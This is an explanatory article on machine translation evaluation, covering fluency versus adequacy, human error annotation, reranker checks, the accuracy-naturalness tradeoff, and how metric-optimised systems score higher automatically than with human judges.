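"The appeal was lodged by Ms Nelson yesterday" is clear and grammatical, so a reader without the recording or the case papers can't find the mistake in it. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated "good morning" as "attack them", which is also clear and grammatical.

*Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) is a pilot study of how translation mistakes affect trust. Martindale and Carpuat showed 89 American adults five news translations, all supposedly from one system. The first three were good. For the fourth, a control group saw another good translation, a second group saw a fluent but misleading one, and a third saw a clumsy one that kept more of the meaning. The fifth was the same good translation for everyone. Participants rated their trust in each translation, then saw a human translation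 of the same passage and could revise their rating.

The clumsy translation lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, and the next good translation restored it. The misleading translation lowered trust by only 0.21, which did not differ significantly from the control group. Even after participants had seen the human translation, their average trust in the misleading one did not fall but went from 3.00 to 3.11, a change that chance could easily explain.

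Martindale and Carpuat's study had one example of each kind of error, and participants had nothing to lose by being misled. They also did not check whether participants noticed that the human translation contradicted the machine translation. Some participants may have missed the contradiction, and others may have noticed it but not cared.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger follow-up, *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, in which mistakes had minor consequences. They asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. For each of her messages, the visitors saw the Spanish and an English translation, chose which of two pictures showed the place, and learned whether they were right. In one message, she said she had stepped on letters and signs of many languages, meaning a decorated floor. The translation began "Write letters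 and signs", and the wrong picture showed a wall of handwritten notes.

Visitors with little or no Spanish chose wrongly more often after misleading translations like this one. Those with good Spanish did about as well as with correct translations, though there were only 36 of them. Visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes of meaning. Confidence in their choices did not depend on the type of error.

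Once visitors found out what had gone wrong, they were less willing to use the translator again after misleading errors that had led them to a wrong answer than after changes of meaning that had not. Clumsy but harmless translations also made them less willing. In ordinary use, though, nobody tells readers that the name was wrong, so they may go on trusting the translator.

### Human judges who have the source

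Judging adequacy requires someone who can compare the output with the source, or at least with a trustworthy reference. In the 2005 evaluation that Callison-Burch and colleagues examined, judges still rated fluency and adequacy from 1 to 5, as in ARPA's evaluations, and they rated fluency before they saw the reference translation.

The WMT translation competition dropped separate fluency ratings in 2017, partly because earlier studies had found that fluency and adequacy ratings rise and fall together. But Martindale and Carpuat concluded from their experiment that if fluency overshadows adequacy in people's minds, a single adequacy rating may actually measure overall quality.

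Marking individual errors leaves less room for an overall impression. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes the main methods in use. In direct assessment, the judge gives each translation a score from 0 to 100. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), the judge, usually an expert, marks each faulty stretch of text with a severity and a category, and the penalties add up to a score. The categories distinguish accuracy errors from errors of style or grammar, so an evaluator can total them separately. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the judge marks errors and their severity but not their category, which saves time, and then gives a score from 0 to 100.

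ESA's severity levels still partly preserve the distinction. The guidelines in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) define a major error as one that misrepresents the source or confuses the meaning, and a minor error as an imperfection that leaves the core message intact. Unsupported extra text always counts as major. Omitted text can't be marked, so judges mark a "missing" label instead. Under these rules, "Nelson" would be a major error, a dropped "the" would be at most a minor one, and "filed" for "lodged" would not be an error.

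Their study also supports showing judges several translations at once. Professional translators rated English-to-Japanese output from nine machine systems and one human translator. With three translations on the screen instead of one, the time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two judges' scores fell from 20 points to 17. A translation's position on the screen had little effect on its score, and appearing beside stronger translations lowered the score by only about half a point.

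Two of the machine systems scored higher than the human translator in every layout. Serious errors are rare in output this good, so an evaluator must either read a great many sentences or have a way to choose the ones worth reading. But when Zouhar and Kocmi reviewed 82 papers on translation models from leading 2025 conferences, they found that 55 reported no human evaluation.

### Checking a reranker pair by pair

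To evaluate a reranker, judges need to read only the sentences where the language model's score changed the winning output, because the score had no effect on the output for the rest.

1. Run the system on a test set with λ = 0 and again with the chosen weight, and keep everything else the same. Collect every sentence for which the two outputs differ. With shallow fusion, compare the final outputs, since the lists of hypotheses will differ as well.
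2. If there are too many to judge, take a random sample, but keep every pair that differs in a name, a number or a negation, or by several words in length. When estimating totals, count each sampled pair for the number of pairs it stands for.
3. Give bilingual readers the source sentence, or listeners the recording, with the two outputs in random order and no sign of which system produced which. Ask first which output conveys the source more fully and correctly, and allow "the same" as an answer. Have the judges mark what each output lost, added or changed.
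4. Ask about fluency afterwards, preferably of different people who see only the outputs. A judge who has just approved a smooth sentence may look less hard for what is missing from it.
5. Have at least two people judge each pair, and repeat some pairs to see whether the judges agree with themselves.
6. Count gains and losses separately for each type of word, and report adequacy and fluency side by side.

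Names need extra care in speech because a listener may not be able to tell "Nilsen" from "Nelson" by ear, so the judges should have a checked list of the names in the recordings. Disagreement among judges is also normal. Sharma and colleagues' judges were unanimous on only 48.1% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the language model changes the winner for 200 of 2,000 recordings, and that the judges find the following.

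| What differs between the two outputs | Adequacy better with the language model | Adequacy worse | The same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 96 | 24 | 40 |
| Names | 6 | 17 | 5 |
| Numbers and negations | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| All | 105 | 47 | 48 |

Overall, the language model helps more than twice as often as it hurts, and WER would probably improve, as in the invented tuning set with 30 names. But it spoils nearly three names for every one it corrects. If changes to names were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 17 would occur only about 3.5% of the time. For numbers and negations, 3 corrections and 6 new errors are too few to tell whether the model helps or hurts, so the developer would need more recordings that contain them.

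The fluency judgments might be 126 better and 22 worse. Averaging them with adequacy into one quality score would make the case for the language model look even stronger and hide the 17 spoiled names. A developer who has separate fluency and adequacy counts can lower λ, subtract the internal language model, or keep the main model's choice wherever the two outputs differ in a name, and then judge the newly changed pairs again.

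## What metrics reward when adequacy and fluency disagree

Judging adequacy and fluency separately is worth the extra work only if one can improve while the other gets worse, and researchers have disagreed about whether that happens. Raters tend to give a translation high scores on both or low scores on both. Yet a tradeoff seems intuitive, because capturing every detail of the source can make a sentence clumsy. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, showed that both views can be true because they describe different comparisons.

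### Simpson's paradox in translation scores

Suppose, with invented scores out of 25, that a system offers three translations of an easy sentence and three of a hard one.

| | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, translation A | 23 | 25 |
| Easy sentence, translation B | 24 | 24 |
| Easy sentence, translation C | 25 | 23 |
| Hard sentence, translation A | 13 | 15 |
| Hard sentence, translation B | 14 | 14 |
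| Hard sentence, translation C | 15 | 13 |

Among the translations of either sentence, fluency falls by one point for each point that adequacy rises, a correlation of −1. Across all six translations the correlation is +0.95, because the easy sentence's translations score ten points higher on both. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The pooled figure mostly reflects how hard each sentence is to translate, which does not help in choosing among translations of the same sentence.

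Lim and colleagues give a real example with three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book." They computed each rating by starting at 25 and subtracting 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor error that human annotators had marked. They used a multilingual translation model to estimate the two noisy-channel scores, shown here in nats.

| German verb | Adequacy | Fluency | log p(x\|y) | log p(y) |
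|---|---|---|---|---|
| *gab* ("gave") | 23.0 | 25.0 | −10.81 | −56.0 |
| *habe … ausgestellt* ("issued") | 24.3 | 24.7 | −6.13 | −64.0 |
| *stellte … aus* ("issued", in a tense typical of formal writing) | 25.0 | 23.0 | −6.44 | −70.0 |

A system that ranked these by log p(x|y) + λ log p(y) would choose either *gab* or *habe … ausgestellt*, depending on λ. The channel model scores *habe … ausgestellt* 4.68 nats higher and the language model scores *gab* 8 nats higher, so the choice flips at λ = 4.68/8 = 0.59. Above that weight the system picks *gab*, the vaguer "gave". It would never choose *stellte … aus*, which scores lower than *habe … ausgestellt* under both models even though human raters gave it the highest adequacy. The channel model is therefore only a rough substitute for human adequacy ratings.

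Bayes' theorem suggests why the two scores trade off. For a given source x, log p(x|y) + log p(y) equals log p(y|x) plus a constant. If all the candidates on a list have about the same p(y|x), a candidate that is 2 nats higher than another on one score must be about 2 nats lower on the other. An n-best list nearly meets this condition because it contains only hypotheses to which the main model gives a high probability. Lim and colleagues also ran a simulation with random numbers in place of sentences, and the trade-off was stronger when they kept only the 10% of candidates with the highest p(y|x). The trade-off is therefore likely to be strong among the candidates being reranked.

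Lim and colleagues found the same pattern in real translations by people and machines. Across three whole collections, the model's estimates of p(x|y) and p(y) had correlations of 0.63 to 0.69, but the correlation was negative among translations of the same source sentence in most cases. Human ratings of fluency and accuracy for WMT submissions had a pooled correlation of 0.39, and the correlations within a sentence were again mostly negative. They were also mostly negative in ratings of Russian learner translators, but there the pooled correlation was about zero (−0.09). Lim and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect, since 64% of those sentences had perfect ratings for fluency and 71% for accuracy.

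The Bayesian argument explains the model's scores better than it explains the human ratings. Across sentences, the strength of the trade-off between p(x|y) and p(y) had almost no correlation with the strength of the trade-off between human ratings of adequacy and fluency (0.00 in one collection and 0.02 in the other). One reason for the mismatch is that p(y) penalizes longer translations.

### Why the most accurate system is unlikely to be the most natural

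Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, that optimising a system for any single accuracy score must eventually make its output less natural.

Their proof depends on how they define accuracy and naturalness. A system's accuracy is its average score on any metric that compares the output with the source, a reference translation or both. BLEU is an accuracy metric in this sense, and so are learned metrics such as MetricX and COMET, although the ratings used to train them partly reflect fluency. Naturalness is a property of all the system's outputs taken together. A system is perfectly natural if no critic could reliably tell its outputs from text originally written in the target language. By this definition, a program that ignored the source and printed random sentences from German newspapers would be perfectly natural, even though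 its outputs would be useless as translations.

The argument then has three steps:

1. Take the system with the highest possible accuracy score. Its outputs contain each phrase and construction with a certain frequency.
2. For the system to be perfectly natural, those frequencies must match the ones in native text. Flamich and colleagues assume that the standard for native text does not depend on the source language. Otherwise, natural German would mean one thing when translating from Spanish and another when translating from Japanese.
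3. Nothing in the accuracy score makes the two sets of frequencies match, so a perfect match would be a coincidence.

They also define a function A(N), the best accuracy that any system can reach if its naturalness is at least N:

A(N) = max accuracy(Q), over all systems Q with naturalness(Q) ≥ N

A(N) is the highest accuracy a system can reach with naturalness of at least N. Raising N rules out some systems and adds no new ones, so A(N) can never increase. If the measure of distance from native text is also convex, the curve is concave, so each equal gain in naturalness lowers the highest possible accuracy by at least as much as the one before. A system on the sloping part of the curve can improve one quality only by giving up some of the other.

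Flamich and colleagues illustrate this with the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The translation "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps that information but sounds odd. They know of no metric that checks for such a loss.

The proof does not quantify the trade-off. Flamich and colleagues expect it to be mild between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and stronger between distant ones such as German and Japanese. Their notion of naturalness is stricter than fluency. A faultless German translation of a month of Kenyan local news would differ from German newspapers in subject matter, so a critic could tell them apart even if every sentence read well. Readers may therefore not see some of the unavoidable loss of naturalness as a fault.

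They also tried to trace the curve. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in the 2024 WMT test set. For each sentence they picked the candidate with the highest value of

accuracy score + β × (log probability of the candidate under a language model ÷ its number of tokens)

and repeated this for values of β from 0.0001 to 10,000. This is reranking with a length-normalised language-model score, with β in the place of λ. As they raised β, average accuracy fell and average naturalness rose, both when they measured accuracy by COMET and when they measured it by chrF, which counts matching character sequences.

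The paper presents the shape of the curve as confirmation of the theorem, but the procedure guarantees that shape. With a fixed list of candidates, a higher β can only move the choice towards candidates with a better language-model score, at the same or lower accuracy. The positions of real systems are better evidence. All the systems in that year's competition lay below the curve, and the ones that human judges ranked best lay closest to it.

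In human ratings of the same competition, the weaker systems with better adequacy also had better fluency, but among the strongest systems better adequacy went with worse fluency, most clearly in translation from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. The translation company Unbabel had the leading system on automatic metrics, but human judges preferred others. Flamich and colleagues attribute this to the system's optimisation for COMET, which left it with high adequacy but weaker fluency.

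### When both improve

The theorem restricts only systems that have reached the curve. A system below it can improve in both adequacy and fluency, and weak systems usually do. For example, Miao and colleagues' changes to training improved human ratings of both. In Müller and colleagues' tests, reconstruction raised adequacy but somewhat reduced fluency, even though their system was far from any limit when used outside its training domain. A loss of fluency therefore does not show that a system has reached the limit, because the training method may have caused it.

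Very good translations often combine adequacy and fluency. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) includes an extra analysis of English-to-Serbian translations, in which one researcher marked both errors and "rewards", passages that depart from the wording of the source but keep its full meaning and sound completely natural. Of the 15 translations without errors, 11 contained rewarded passages.

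Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest share of its words in errors (5.8%) and a larger share in rewarded passages (3.6%) than most of the nine translations compared. The GemTrans system had the largest share in rewarded passages (5.7%), but 9.6% of its words were in errors, many of them in grammatical agreement. The percentages are rough because the researcher covered 40 documents alone, but they show that a translator can find wording that is both faithful and idiomatic.

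### Which of the two a metric follows

Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One*, used human ratings to measure how often adequacy and fluency rank two systems differently. They took the MQM error annotations from five WMT test sets of 2023 and 2024, added up each system's penalties for adequacy errors and for fluency errors, and compared the systems in pairs. The two totals ranked the systems in opposite orders in 133 of 463 pairs, with the rate ranging from 26% to 33% across test sets.

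In such a disputed pair, a metric that gives a single score can match the adequacy ranking or the fluency ranking, but not both. The table shows how often several metrics agreed with the overall human ranking, which adds all penalties together, and whether they matched adequacy or fluency in the disputed pairs.

| Metric | Agreement with overall human ranking | Disputed pairs: followed adequacy | Disputed pairs: followed fluency |
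|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL (learned, no reference) | 89% | 78% | 22% |
| MetricX-24 (learned) | 88% | 64% | 36% |
| COMET (learned) | 85% | 67% | 33% |
| BLEU | 73% | 71% | 29% |
| Perplexity under a language model | 70% | 38% | 62% |

The perplexity came from Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, which scored the translations without the source or a reference. Perplexity picked the better system 70% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance and close to BLEU's 73%. It could do this without the source because better systems tend to be better at both adequacy and fluency, as in the pooled figures of Lim and colleagues. When adequacy and fluency favored the same system, perplexity picked the better one 81% of the time and BLEU 74%. A fluency score can therefore do well in a broad comparison of systems and still be a poor guide to which output kept the meaning.

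Most of the metrics leaned towards adequacy, partly because of how researchers test them. The tests compare a metric's ranking of systems with the overall human ranking, which itself followed adequacy in 86% of the pairs where adequacy and fluency disagreed. The overall human score is the sum of the adequacy and fluency penalties, so the one that varies more between systems largely decides the ranking. If one system has 4 penalty points for adequacy and 1 for fluency, and another has 2 and 1.5, the second ranks higher because its total is 3.5 rather than 5, although its fluency is worse. In the five test sets, the variance between systems was three times as large for adequacy as for fluency (0.36 against 0.12).

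Shayegh and colleagues give two possible reasons for this. Annotators may penalize adequacy errors more heavily because they consider them more serious, or the systems in the competition may differ more in adequacy than in fluency. To measure the effect of the choice of systems, they divided the variation between systems by the variation among each system's sentences. Heavier penalties increase both, so their effect cancels out. The ratio was still 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency.

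They then built a more balanced set of systems without collecting new ratings. For each sentence, they ranked the existing translations by adequacy and gave the best to one artificial system, the second best to another, and so on. They did the same for fluency. The combined set contained systems that differed strongly in each quality.

On the original systems, CometKiwi XXL came first of 13 metrics, agreeing with the human ranking on 88.9% of pairs, and a version of MetricX that the researchers trained themselves came seventh, with 86.2%. On the balanced set, the MetricX version came third with 83.3% and CometKiwi XXL seventh with 80.5%. CometKiwi XXL leans further towards adequacy, which gave it an advantage on the original set. A developer who picks the winning metric from such a test and then optimises a translation system for it also tilts the system towards adequacy.

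A metric that favours adequacy may still miss a wrong name. *REBEAL* (2026) reports a related test, in which researchers swapped names in the reference translations and ranked nine systems again. Eight of the 36 system pairs changed order under chrF, and eight did under BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare an output with the reference. Only two or three pairs changed order under two learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX-24. These metrics also take the source as input, so they may have discounted the corrupted references. But a metric that gave names little weight would also be stable, so the result doesn't show whether they would penalise "Nelson" for "Nilsen".

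### Why the right balance depends on the task

Shayegh and colleagues kept the larger penalties for adequacy errors because these reflect how serious translation experts believe the errors are. They removed only the effect of which systems happened to compete, to study the metrics more clearly, and they accept that another evaluator might want to keep that effect. They call the balance a "task-specific design choice" and do not recommend that every metric split disputed pairs evenly. Their balanced set consists entirely of artificial systems, so it may not represent any real choice between translators.

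How much an error matters depends on how the reader will use the text. Lim and colleagues put accuracy first for legal texts and suggest that fluency may take priority in informal conversation. Flamich and colleagues make a similar distinction between scientific or legal documents and literature. A reader of a court report can tolerate a stiff sentence, but naming the wrong appellant makes the report useless. In a translated novel, stiff prose throughout may do more harm than one slightly inexact adjective.

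These examples concern differences of degree, such as "gave" versus "issued" a refund. Changing a name is hard to justify no matter how much weight fluency gets against adequacy, because a different surname seldom improves fluency in a way that helps the reader.

An evaluator with a task in mind can state the balance between adequacy and fluency in advance, just as they can state how many ordinary errors one wrong name counts for. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) makes this balance an explicit parameter of tests that compare metrics. Reporting adequacy and fluency scores separately also lets readers with a different task apply their own weights.

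### When learned metrics choose the output

Whether a metric favors adequacy or fluency matters more now that metrics also choose translations. Many current systems rerank candidates using learned metrics or a large language model as a judge. In the 2025 competition, 11 of the 36 participating teams reported using minimum Bayes risk decoding, which uses a metric to measure how similar each candidate is to the others and outputs the one with the highest average similarity. Nine teams reported using quality estimation, which scores each candidate against the source without a reference.

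The WMT25 organisers published an automatic ranking before the human results were ready, and warned that it might favour systems that had used reranking (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). For most language pairs, they averaged five scores, two from large language models acting as judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and three from learned metrics (MetricX-24, xCOMET and CometKiwi), then rescaled the average so that the best system got 1. They hoped that mixing different kinds of scorer would reduce the bias, but admitted that some teams had used the same kind of model judge to train their systems.

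Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. In the human evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 pairs. Human judges rated most pairs on a scale from 0 to 100, and the table gives their scores for six of those pairs.

| Translation from English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score (automatic rank 1.0) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, automatic rank |
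|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 | 4.0 |
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 4.4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 4.4 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 2.5 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 1.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | 5.8 |

The developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high reward. The rewards came from a larger version of xCOMET and from DeepSeek V3, a language model acting as a judge. Kocmi and colleagues think this may explain the gap between the two rankings. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking.

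The automatic ranking used a smaller xCOMET model and different language-model judges than the rewards did. The bias seems to have carried over anyway, as one would expect if related metrics have similar errors.

Although it was optimised for metrics, Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first with human judges in ten language pairs among systems with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters. This training may well have improved it, but by less than you would expect from its automatic scores.

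The Arabic result is a different and more extreme failure, in which many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect the task required. Kocmi and colleagues say that metrics without a reference would probably overlook this because they aren't given the target language. CometKiwi gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 0.658 and GPT-4.1 only 0.534, whereas people gave them 3.2 and 77.0. The two model judges gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 and 76 out of 100 even though their prompt named the target language. Text in the wrong variety can be fluent and keep the content, so fluency and adequacy scores may not reveal the problem unless the judge knows which variety was requested.

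### Picking one translation out of eight

Ranking systems is easier than choosing a translation, because averages over hundreds of passages smooth out a metric's mistakes. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested scorers on the harder task, using 198 English passages with Chinese translations and 200 with Russian ones from the 2025 human evaluation. For each passage, they randomly drew eight translations from the outputs of up to 18 systems and compared each scorer's ranking with the ranking from human scores.

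Wu and colleagues tried two kinds of scorer. A learned metric scored each translation separately, using the source but no reference. A model judge compared each of the eight translations with every other, naming the better one or declaring a tie. A translation gained a point for each win and lost one for each defeat, a voting method they trace to the thirteenth-century writer Ramon Llull. They ran every comparison twice, with the order swapped, because a judge may favour whichever translation it reads first.

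They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation. Eight translations make 28 pairs, and the correlation is the number of pairs that the metric or judge puts in the same order as the humans, minus the number it puts in the reverse order, divided by 28. The table shows the best metric and several judges, but omits the variants that reasoned longer before answering.

| Scorer | Correlation, Chinese | Correlation, Russian | Verdict changed with order, Chinese | Verdict changed with order, Russian |
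|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best learned metric (a version of CometKiwi) | 0.05 | 0.09 | never | never |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 0.16 | 51% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.17 | 0.22 | 31% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 18% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.31 | 14% | 10% |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.05 means that about 15 of 28 pairs are in the right order, and a correlation of 0.31 means that about 18 are. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest correlation for Chinese, 0.23, when it used longer reasoning.

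The best judges picked the translation that people had rated highest for 22% of the Chinese passages and 37% of the Russian ones, compared with about 12.5% for a random choice. Missing the top-rated translation may matter little if the one picked was rated nearly as high.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the learned metrics "completely fail" at this task. Their figures justify preferring the judges, but the test would have been hard for any scorer. The human annotators did not agree closely, with correlations of 0.23 for Chinese and 0.36 for Russian on passages that all of them scored. The organisers had also used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would rate, so translations with low metric scores were largely missing from the pool. Some of the remaining systems had already used metrics in training or reranking, which leaves less for a similar metric to detect.

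The eight candidates also came from different systems, whereas a reranker usually chooses among one system's hypotheses. Those hypotheses tend to resemble one another more, so the correlations could well be lower in reranking.

For their competition entry, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each translate a document and then revise the translation seven times. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the best version from each model and then the better of those two, which meant comparing its own translation with GPT-5.4's. The team's test used translations from the previous year's systems, so it did not measure whether Gemini favoured its own.

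The judge was told to pick the translation that is "more accurate and more natural in the target language". When one translation is more accurate and the other more natural, this instruction does not settle which to pick. The verdict does not show which quality decided it, and a developer who wanted to give adequacy more weight would have no number to adjust. One remedy would be to ask about accuracy first, and about naturalness only when the judge finds no difference in accuracy.

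### Choosing with one score and grading with another

Reranking by a metric inflates the scores on that metric. Suppose eight translations are equally good, and the metric's errors are random with a standard deviation of 5 points out of 100. The highest of the eight scores will then be about 7 points above the translations' true quality on average. A developer who reranks by this metric and also reports it will see a gain of about 7 points, even though the chosen translation is no better than the others.

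A second metric helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. If the two metrics' errors had a correlation of 0.7, the second would still show a gain of about 5 points. This fits what happened to Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose rewards and automatic grades came from related scorers.

The same holds for the language models first used for reranking. For a fixed list of hypotheses, raising λ can never lower the winning hypothesis's language-model score. A drop in perplexity after reranking is therefore not evidence of better output, because it would occur even if every change made the output worse.

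An output should not be graded with the same score that chose it, or with a closely related one. When a learned metric or a model judge has reranked translations, people should grade the chosen translation by comparing it with the source. People still evaluate the systems at WMT (2026).

Metrics can reduce the number of human ratings required without replacing them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation*, adapt a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to the comparison of two translation systems. People rate both systems on a small random sample of sentences, and the metric scores both on all of them. The estimated difference in quality is

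w × (metric's average difference on the unrated sentences) + average over the rated sentences of (human difference − w × metric's difference)

where w sets how much the metric counts. Suppose, with invented numbers and w = 1, that the metric puts a reranked system 4 points ahead on 1,800 unrated sentences. On 200 rated ones it also puts that system 4 points ahead, but people put it only 1 point ahead. The estimate is 4 + (1 − 4) = 1 point. The human sample has corrected the metric's bias, and the result would be right on average however large that bias was.

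The saving in human ratings depends on how closely the metric follows people's judgments from sentence to sentence. When unrated sentences greatly outnumber rated ones, the share of ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between differences in metric scores and differences in human ratings. A correlation of 0.6 would save 36% of the ratings, and one of 0.1 would save only 1%.
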